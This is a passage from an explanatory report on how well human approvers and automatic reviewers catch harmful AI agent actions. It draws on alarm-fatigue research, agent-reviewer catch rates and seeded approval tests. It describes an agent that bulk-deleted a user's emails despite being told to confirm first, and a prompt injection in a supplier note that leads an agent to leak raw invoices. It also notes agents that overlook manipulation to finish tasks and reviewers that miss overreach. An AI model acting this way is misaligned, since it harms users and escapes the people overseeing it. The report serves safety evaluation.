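An agent could easily cause a flood of notices. If the company's agent took its 10,000 actions a month during 160 working hours and sent a notice of each, the manager would receive more than ten every ten minutes. To bring the average down to one every ten minutes, the company could send notices of only about 960 actions. That would cover the month's 400 payments and about a third of its 1,600 emails, but none of the 8,000 file operations. Cutting notices lowers coverage but makes the remaining ones harder to miss. The manager also has other work, so even one notice every ten minutes is probably too many.

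### The Milford Haven explosion

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, and the overflow eventually broke a pipe in the system that carries waste gas to the flare.

The operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, and HSE's investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes. With two operators on duty, that was about 125 each in ten minutes, more than 12 times the limit that the standards now recommend. Priority levels were little help, because the plant classed 87% of its alarms as high priority, compared with a current target of about 5%.

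The operators had five hours but didn't find out what was wrong. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the closed valve as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but we can't tell from the accident whether fewer alarms alone would have prevented the explosion while the screen still showed the valve as open. A manager who received accurate notices of 40 small file changes might also struggle to see that the agent was dismantling a shared folder.

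### Why engineers credit an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction

Layer-of-protection analysis is a method for estimating how often an accident will happen despite a plant's safeguards. The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. If a tank's level control fails once in ten years, and the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the tank overflows once in 100 years. The alarm and the operator reduce the risk tenfold, which is a catch rate of 90%.

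An analyst may normally claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from having an operator respond to an alarm. Bridges and colleagues say that even under excellent working conditions, people fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often. HSE also treats a failure rate of one in ten as typical of a well-designed system, and one in 100 as the best achievable where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a company claims more than a tenfold reduction, the whole chain, including the sensor, the operator and the operator's equipment, has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

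Even the tenfold credit has conditions. Bridges and colleagues let analysts assume it without further calculation only if all of these hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- Written instructions state when to act and what to do.
- One person can carry out the response.
- The operator can see whether the response is working.

Otherwise the company has to justify the credit by calculation or drills. If the estimated failure rate is above one in ten, the operator earns no credit. In the calculation, failure is certain if the operator has too little time, and barely adequate time multiplies the error rate by ten. The safeguard must also be independent of the original fault, so analysts can't count on operators to correct their own mistakes. Whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present.

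Bridges and colleagues report drills in which supervisors at three companies handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response. In all 98 drills the operator did the right thing in time, taking between two and seven minutes on average against deadlines of 10 to 30 minutes. By the rule of three, operators would probably fail fewer than about 3% of such drills. But in a real emergency, operators have no card and must pick out the alarm among others and believe it, so the drills are evidence only of how well they respond after that.

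Companies may give ordinary alarms too much credit. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the operator's response really has a 90% chance of success.

A notice of an agent's action would rarely qualify, because it seldom allows 15 minutes or comes with instructions, and companies don't drill office managers in canceling payments. It also may not be independent. If the agent writes the notice, the forged invoice that deceived the agent also affects what the manager reads, which might be "Paid the March invoice from your usual supplier". The 90% is therefore a ceiling, because it was reached by trained people responding to a signal that something was wrong, and most notices signal only that something has happened.

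### Alarms that are usually false

People respond less to alarms that have often been wrong. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

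If people who match in this way can't tell true alarms from false ones, their catch rate equals the share of alarms that are true. With 25% true alarms, they ignore three quarters of the real problems. This is often a mistake. Responding to every alarm pays whenever

share of alarms that are true × loss avoided > cost of responding

so at 25% it pays if the loss is more than four times the cost of a response. Checking a payment takes a few minutes, and a forged invoice may cost thousands of dollars.

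*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of people working with fallible warning or diagnostic systems. People's performance rose roughly in a straight line with the system's reliability. When reliability was below about 70%, people did worse with the system than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they had less time to check for themselves.

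The 70% figure isn't a safe target for a monitor that watches an agent and warns the manager. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of actions correctly, but it sends nine true warnings and about 100 false ones. The manager sees only the warnings, and about 8% of them are correct. Under strict matching, the manager would catch about 8% of the harmful actions flagged, far less than the monitor's accuracy suggests.

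People usually do better than strict matching because a warning contains information. Only 7% of the alerts in the Seoul emergency department were justified, yet doctors heeded 46% of the justified ones, since they could judge each alert by the drug and the patient. A bare notice that "1 file was modified" gives the manager little to judge by. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, operators who get too many alarms even when the plant is stable lose trust in all of them and get used to ignoring them.

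### Abnormal scans that nobody follows up

Like passive prescribing alerts, hospital messages about test results don't delay any action, but the doctor has weeks to respond.

*Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh et al., 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a US veterans' hospital and its clinics. Doctors left 18.1% of the alerts unopened for two weeks. After four weeks, 7.7% of the abnormal results had received no timely follow-up. Nearly all of those results later led to further tests or treatment.

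Opening the message made little difference. Follow-up was late or missing for 7.3% of the alerts that doctors opened and 9.7% of those they didn't, a gap that chance could explain. Some doctors who never opened the alert must have learned of the result in another way, and some who opened it did not follow up in time. A company that counts opened notices as reviewed actions would overlook people who open a notice and fail to act on it.

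When the system alerted two doctors about a scan instead of one, the odds that the patient didn't get timely follow-up doubled, perhaps because each doctor expected the other to act. When the radiologist also spoke to someone directly, those odds fell by almost 90%. The data are observational, and radiologists presumably spoke to someone about the most alarming scans, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the doubling is a reason to be wary of sending an agent's notices to a shared channel that no one person is responsible for watching.

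The same group found a similar pattern for alerts about 1,163 abnormal laboratory results in 2010. Doctors left 10.2% of the alerts unopened, and 6.8% of the results lacked follow-up within 30 days. Again, the difference in follow-up between opened and unopened alerts was not statistically significant.

Follow-up on more than 90% of results is much better than anything measured for agent approvals. But the doctors had ordered the tests and were expecting answers, and a specialist or laboratory had already marked each reported finding as abnormal. A person who receives an agent's notice usually isn't expecting it, and nobody has marked it as a problem. If doctors in these conditions still fail to act on about one abnormal result in 14 within a month, a manager with ten minutes and an unmarked notice will fail far more often.

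### Watching an agent and interrupting it

Anthropic interprets two trends in its Claude Code data as a sign that some users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the figures, which Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

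That interpretation is plausible, but other things could produce the same figures. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. The default has since changed, so new users now start with a different setting.

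A user may interrupt an agent because it is slow, has misunderstood the design or is doing something the user no longer needs, so an interruption doesn't prove that the user caught anything harmful. An experienced user would interrupt 90 of every 1,000 turns. If one of those 1,000 turns contained a harmful action, at most one of the 90 interruptions could have caught it, and it might have come after the command had run. Some of the increase in interruptions with experience may also reflect a change in how people object. A new user who dislikes a command refuses it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to object.

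*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with agents that operate a screen, gives more direct evidence that watching helps. It covered 16 kinds of dark pattern, meaning web design that steers users into choices against their interests. In one example, an agent subscribing to a content creator took a trick question at face value and consented to personalized advertising without asking the user. The experiment compared an agent working alone, people working alone, and people who watched the agent and could take over or hand back control at any time.

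Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the traps, but people and agents together still fell for some of them. Watching was mentally demanding, and people's attention narrowed to part of what was happening. They couldn't rely on the agent to warn them, because agents often failed to recognize the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. The person gets no separate notice that something is wrong, so before the agent presses the next button, they have to spot for themselves a box that the site has already ticked.

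### The deleted inbox

A person can notice a problem at once and still be too late to prevent the damage, as in the inbox incident that Yan recounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, was using the agent OpenClaw to manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

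*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The instruction to check with her had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was much larger. The likely cause is compaction. When an agent's record of a task outgrows the amount of text the model can handle, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary and can lose an instruction in the process. The safeguard was therefore not independent in the engineers' sense, because the same model had to remember the rule and obey it.

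She was watching and understood immediately, so of the three times in the race, only the time to act was too long. A message typed on a phone was just more text for the agent to process, and the stop that worked was in another room. If the agent was deleting two emails a second, it would have deleted another 180 during a 90-second run to that room.

Each deletion is a separate harmful action with its own deadline for stopping it, so stopping the agent late still saved the emails it had not yet deleted. At the same rate, the agent would have deleted 2,400 emails before a manager who took 20 minutes to see the first notice could stop it.

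## Which changes make approvers catch more?

Many approvers in the experiments approved harmful actions even though they had a working refuse button. A company can try to change this by showing approvers better evidence, asking them less often, or making them think harder before they click. Better evidence has the clearest measured effect on people. Automatic reviewers stop more harm than people do in most tests, but nobody has shown that people who review the remaining actions catch more of the harmful ones. Making approvers think harder has had mixed results.

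### Better evidence on the screen

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of evidence directly. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests broke a restriction the user had set.

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
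- The second screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done, in time order.
- The fourth held the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence in a sentence or two above the buttons.

| Screen | Violations approved | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | Median decision time | Workload rating |
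|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds | 27 |
| Arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds | 32 |
| Instructions and history added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds | 44 |
| Linked consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds | 43 |

With each addition, volunteers got better at telling violations from legitimate requests (a higher d′) and also became readier to refuse.

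The gain from the last step is uncertain. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer violations with linked consequences than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The linked screen saved about five seconds per decision, so it may be worth having even if approvers catch no more violations with it than with the log.

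Half of the requests in the study were violations, which makes the extra effort per violation caught look small. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates held, replacing the plain prompt with the last screen would add about 15 hours of reading and 190 wrong refusals for each additional harmful action stopped. If one in 50 were harmful, it would add about 46 minutes and nine wrong refusals. The small company might accept the 15 hours and 190 wrong refusals to prevent a $50,000 loss but not a $500 one, so it makes sense to keep this fuller screen for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

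### Harm that no single action reveals

Approvers can't detect some violations by reading the request, however carefully. In one of Hossain's examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is a violation only because of where the file's contents came from, which the request doesn't show.

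*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists harm from a series of individually harmless tool calls as a distinct way for agents to fail. Its example is an agent that reads sensitive data, forwards it outside and then erases the traces.

Two thirds of the violations in Hossain's study needed information from earlier steps. The linked screen seemed to help with these overall, but not with the hardest ones, which depended on a chain running through several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of those with the linked screen, the same as with the log. Thirty decisions are too few to be conclusive, but a short statement may leave out too much of a long chain. Hossain and colleagues suggest trying a small diagram instead.

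The monitor that traces files for the linked screen detected 95% of violations evident from one request and 86% of those spread over several steps. It detected only 20% of the second group without its memory of earlier steps, and 64% with parts of the event record missing. If an agent uses a service that keeps no usable record, the consequence statement may be incomplete, and an approver who trusts it could do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested how people respond to a wrong statement.

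The monitor can also block actions without involving a person. This cut the number of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor blocked any action it judged a violation or couldn't assess, so when the record had gaps, only 77% of legitimate runs were completed. A company could send the unclear cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

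### Showing what a command will do

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes users' decisions to allow everything to the number of prompts and to prompts that show a command but not its effects. If that is right, showing the effects could improve coverage as well as the catch rate.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested Caper, which observes a command's effects before the approver decides whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of a sealed workspace, runs the command there, and gives an AI approver a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the snapshot.

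In 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked 84% of the harmful commands and 1% of the safe twins, a d′ of about 3.3. A guard model that read only the text blocked 8.8% of each, a d′ of zero. When Caper's approver predicted a command's effects instead of observing them, it reduced the harm about as much but blocked 62% of the safe twins.

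Caper's approver is a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the same report would help people. It should help them somewhat, because it contains information that isn't in the command. The method is also quick, adding about half a second to each command it allows. But it suits only actions that a company can safely try first. A trial run can show that a command will delete a folder, but not that an invoice is forged. And if a trial run sends a real email, nobody can take it back.

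### Fewer requests

An automatic reviewer handles most requests so that people see only a few. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how this works in Codex, where the agent acts freely inside its sandbox. When it needs to cross the sandbox boundary, for instance to reach a blocked website, a second AI agent reviews the request. This reviewer sees the exact request, the user's messages, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the first agent's private reasoning. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

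In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests to act outside the sandbox and denied seven. Codex found another way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Anthropic's reviewer skips read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, and examines most other actions in up to two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's March test, the filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real overstepping actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the reviewer missed 17% and stopped 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer wrong stops, but a company that would lose more from a missed action could reasonably use the filter alone.

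#### What each test set can show

These reviewers' catch rates depend heavily on the test. OpenAI published its figures in April 2026. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Test | Harmful actions stopped | Main limitation |
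|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: artificial cases of overstepping | 90.3% | Real traffic may contain other kinds |
| OpenAI: artificial prompt injections | 99.3% | Falls to 90.2% with destructive deletion and data tampering included |
| OpenAI: hard monitoring benchmark | 96.1% | Refusing any action in the run counts as success |
| Anthropic: real overstepping | 83% | Only 52 cases, all of which somebody had noticed |
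| Anthropic: artificial data leaks | 94.3% | Covers one type of harm |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after fixes | 93% | More malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 19% | Covers only unclear cases |

OpenAI used artificial cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure. Such cases can show which kinds of harm a reviewer recognizes, but not what share of harm it stops in daily work. Anthropic's 52 real cases are closer to daily work, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

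After Apollo's testing helped Anthropic find weaknesses, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context about the environment it protects, and the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Real traffic could be harder in one respect, because it can be less clear whether the user consented than in an attack that sends passwords to a stranger. In most of the missed real cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

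Ji's tasks mostly involve such doubts. The reviewer didn't examine 37% of the agents' state-changing actions, because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 actions it examined, it stopped 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing on these tasks. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since that test in April. Still, a company would most want a person's judgment in cases like these.

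In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running with the reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded without any safeguards, so the test barely measures the reviewer's contribution. It is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. That is well below the 99.3% from OpenAI's own test, perhaps because some attacks succeeded without making a request that the reviewer would examine. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

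Anthropic's study of flagged sessions is the only one that compares human and automatic approval in real work. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The percentages also depend on how Anthropic's safety pipeline selects sessions to flag. If a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, the flagged sessions under automatic review would include many harmless ones, making automatic review look safer than it is. Together with the tester experiment, this study is moderate evidence that automatic review works better than ordinary manual approval.

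An agent that disguises its purpose would lower all of these catch rates, for human approvers as well as automatic ones.

### Do people do better with what is left?

With fewer prompts, people have more time for each. In Yan's study, participants who saw only the requests that a model passed on after automatic review spent an average of 12 seconds on each, compared with about eight in the group that judged every action. They still refused slightly less of the overreach (54% compared with 60%), though chance could explain a difference of that size. They also refused about 11% of the harmless requests that reached them, compared with 6% in the other group. This may not mean that they judged less well, because the model had removed most of the harmless requests, and the three it passed on were probably the ones that looked most like overreach.

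People may also treat the absence of an AI prediction as evidence. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with trouble breathing, who were described in written cases. An AI system gave a prediction for each of three possible causes. For one group of clinicians, it withheld the predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

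| What clinicians saw | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI predictions | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet many seem to have treated it as a hint that the patient didn't. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

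A manager who reads "the automatic reviewer could not decide" might likewise think the reviewer found nothing wrong. A message that explains the reviewer's concern would be more like a medical alert and should work better, though nobody has compared the two wordings for agent requests.

The argument for fewer requests also assumes that people review less reliably as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who stays reliable for a set number of reviews and then declines, to as low as 20% reliability. Because the simulation builds in this decline, cutting requests is bound to help an overloaded reviewer. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers makes the assumption plausible, but testing it would take an experiment that varies the number of prompts and measures the catch rate.

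### Making approvers think harder

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think. An interface might require a reason, impose a delay, or ask for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ways of explaining an AI's advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

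Later results are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's were no better protected against its invented facts. When they didn't have to do this, they relied on the AI more, possibly to make up for the earlier effort. Similarly, physicians in Chanda's study abandoned many correct answers even though they had committed to them first.

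Ghosh's own experiment is closer to agent approval, because its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none. People missed errors least often with the assumption questions and most often with the what-if questions. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so neither set clearly beat having no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found lower odds of an accurate judgment with the assumption questions than with none. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its staff could easily pick the worse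 one.

The Shanghai hospital's warnings provide weak evidence that requiring people to give a reason helps, although a junior doctor elsewhere described choosing whatever reason made sense. An agent's approver would write nearly all of their reasons for harmless requests, and so would get used to writing them without thinking.

A forced delay gives approvers time to check a request but no added reason to check it. Hossain's volunteers took longer when reviewing the log than when reviewing linked consequences, but seemed to catch less. Yan's participants spent longer on each prompt after automatic review, but didn't catch more. Neither study imposed a delay, so this evidence is indirect. A ten-second delay on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would total two hours.

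Having approvers decide before they see the machine's advice is harder with agents, because the agent's request for approval is itself the advice. The office manager could list the invoices that are due, with amounts and bank details, before opening the agent's proposed payments. That would probably catch many forged invoices, but the manager would be doing much of the agent's job. It might be worthwhile for the few largest payments each month.

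### Which remedies improve judgment

Showing approvers relevant evidence is the only change here that has made people better at distinguishing harmful actions from legitimate ones, and the support comes from one exploratory study with 20 people per screen. Showing an AI approver the observed effects of actions greatly improved its ability to do this, so the same change is worth testing with people. Telling approvers to refuse whenever they are in doubt should make them block more harmful actions and more legitimate ones, without making them better at distinguishing the two. Automatic reviewers can distinguish them well, but they take over most of the approver's decisions without improving the rest. There is too little evidence to say whether requiring reasons or adding delays changes how people judge agent actions. Results conflict on forced questions and on having approvers decide first.

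Any change that makes approval take more effort can lead users to turn prompts off, so that they review fewer actions. Raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% makes a company no safer if the fuller screen leads users to bypass the prompts for about 40% of the harmful actions they used to see. The fuller screen therefore suits a few consequential actions better than every command, especially if fixed rules or an automatic reviewer can safely handle the routine ones.

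## How can an organisation measure what its own approvers catch?

Catch rates in the published experiments range from 13.6% to 76%, depending on who the approvers were and what their screens showed, so an organisation can't rely on a published rate to estimate its own. It can measure its own rate with a seeded test, which places known harmful requests among the real ones.

### Running a seeded test

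Suppose the small company wants to know how often its office manager would stop a forged invoice, a leaked file or a bad deletion. Someone else at the company, the tester, could proceed like this:

1. Choose harmful requests that resemble real ones, preferably from past incidents and near misses. A payment to the usual supplier with changed bank details is a fair test. A million-dollar payment to an unknown firm is too easy. The tester writes down beforehand why each request is harmful.
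2. Make sure that none can take effect. Anthropic's vendor changed only the displayed text of a prompt. A company could instead have its software discard any approval of a seeded request. Either way, the tester should first approve each request in a trial run and confirm that nothing happens.
3. Place the requests rarely and at random, perhaps one in 100.
4. Keep the timing and wording ordinary. If the tests always arrive on the first Monday of the month, the manager will soon be careful on Mondays.
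5. Record each decision, how long it took, which documents the manager opened and the reason for any refusal. A manager who refuses a forged invoice because it names the wrong budget has stopped the payment but hasn't recognized the forgery.
6. Add harmless look-alikes, such as a change of bank details that the supplier really has made. The evidence that separates them from the harmful requests must be somewhere the manager can find it.

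The look-alikes show whether refusals are related to harm. Suppose two managers each refuse 10 of 50 seeded requests. One also refuses 1 of 50 look-alikes, for a d′ of about 1.2. The other refuses 10 of 50 look-alikes, for a d′ of 0, so their 20% catch rate reflects a general readiness to refuse.

Tests can disrupt work. If the tester replaces the text of a real prompt, a refusal also delays the harmless action behind it, and the agent has to ask again. A manager who spots the forged prompt may phone the bank, so someone has to be ready to explain that it was a test. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If a low score costs them money, their safest response is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

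Because a seeded request starts on the approver's screen, the test does not measure coverage or effect. To check coverage, the tester can have the agent attempt harmful actions in a copy of the company's systems and count how many produce a prompt. To check effect, the tester can refuse some of those prompts and see whether the agent stops.

The method also works for the other kinds of approval. For sampled review, the tester plants an entry in the agent's log. For sign-off, the tester can add a false line to the month's payment report and remove it before the accounts close. For notification, the tester sends notice of a fictitious payment and records whether the manager tries to cancel it in time.

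### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience with seeded tests. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it had planted one. Many countries require the technology, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

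Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues provide the best evidence that such scores reflect how well screeners find real items, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the results from 1,199,838 planted images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with those from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of finding the real item were almost half again as high for each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score.

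The scores on planted images overstated how well screeners caught real threats, though. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats. Earlier work had found that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The airport also replaced as little as 10% of its images a year, so screeners may have learned to recognize some of them. Scores rose over the four years, but the data can't separate improved skill from familiarity with the images. Approvers at a company that reuses the same forged invoice as a test would learn to recognize it much sooner.

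The airport's system also did not record a usable false-stop rate, because it only counted rejections, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Some other systems can measure false alarms because they show complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones. An approval test can measure false stops in the same way, by including harmless actions that look like harmful ones.

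#### Planting items makes harm look more common

The airport's software planted threats in 2.9% of bags, whereas real bombs and guns are extremely rare. The higher rate is partly deliberate, since seeing more threats should keep screeners alert. But it also means that the test improves the conditions under which it measures screeners. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer of the objects in each picture when targets are rare, so rarity affects how they search before they decide whether a target is present.

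If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company seeds one in 100, the manager sees harmful requests about 11 times as often as before. In the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, making the tools ten times as common roughly halved the share that people missed, which gives a rough idea of how much seeding could distort the results. Heavy seeding could therefore make careless approvers look fairly good.

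While seeding continues, approvers may also catch more real harm, provided they can't tell the seeded requests from real ones. The measured catch rate would then be about right for that period but too high for the months after the tests stop. A company can check for this by seeding at two frequencies and comparing the catch rates. Anthropic largely avoided the problem by showing each tester a single dangerous command.

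Immediate feedback carries a separate risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the software that no image was planted. Similarly, a manager who refuses a strange payment and then reads "this was not a test" might approve it when it is resubmitted. Revealing the seeded requests later, in a batch, is safer.

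### A test designed for agents

*Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, describes a seeded test for people who approve agent actions. Open-source software makes an agent misbehave in repeatable ways. The agent may change a hidden setting, substitute one action for another, leave out a side effect or write a misleading summary. Before approving, the person types a prediction of what the agent will do, and the software compares it with what the agent does. Sabri counts both the misbehaviors people catch and the clean requests they flag.

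The predictions should help separate people who misunderstood a request from people who understood it and approved it anyway. Making predictions also makes everyone stop and think, so they may catch more than they would with an ordinary confirmation button. Sabri's design includes ordinary confirmation as a comparison, which would show any such difference. It also includes questions written by the agent itself, to test whether a compromised agent could use them to mislead the approver. The poster's abstract reports no results.

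### How many seeded requests are enough?

Suppose the company seeds 50 harmful requests and the manager catches 10. The measured catch rate is 20%, and the simplest 95% confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) = 9% to 31%

The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of 11% to 33%. So the company can rule out a catch rate of 40%, but not 15% or 30%.

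Comparing two catch rates takes more data, because both are uncertain. If the company wants to know whether a new approval screen has raised the rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of seeded requests it needs with each screen is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of finding one that does. For rates of 20% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, which rounds up to 79. The last column of the table assumes that one manager answers 100 requests a week, one of them seeded.

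| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded requests with each screen | Time with each screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 | 20 weeks |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | About 18 months |
| 20% and 30% | 291 | More than 5 years |

With 50 seeded requests per screen, the company would have about a 60% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. If the true rate is 20%, 43 requests are enough to compare one measured rate with a fixed target of 40%.

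A small company can therefore tell whether its approval step is very weak, but not whether a modest redesign has helped. An organization with 50 such managers could collect 79 results in two weeks. Seeding more often would also save time, but would cause more distortion.

These calculations treat every seeded request as separate evidence. But if the 50 requests are five tricks repeated ten times each, a manager who misses a trick once will probably miss it again. If the manager's results on the same trick have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 requests carry about as much information as 18 independent ones (50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The interval widens to roughly 8% to 43%, which now includes 40%. This is one reason *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large and representative library of threat items.

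#### Scores for individual approvers

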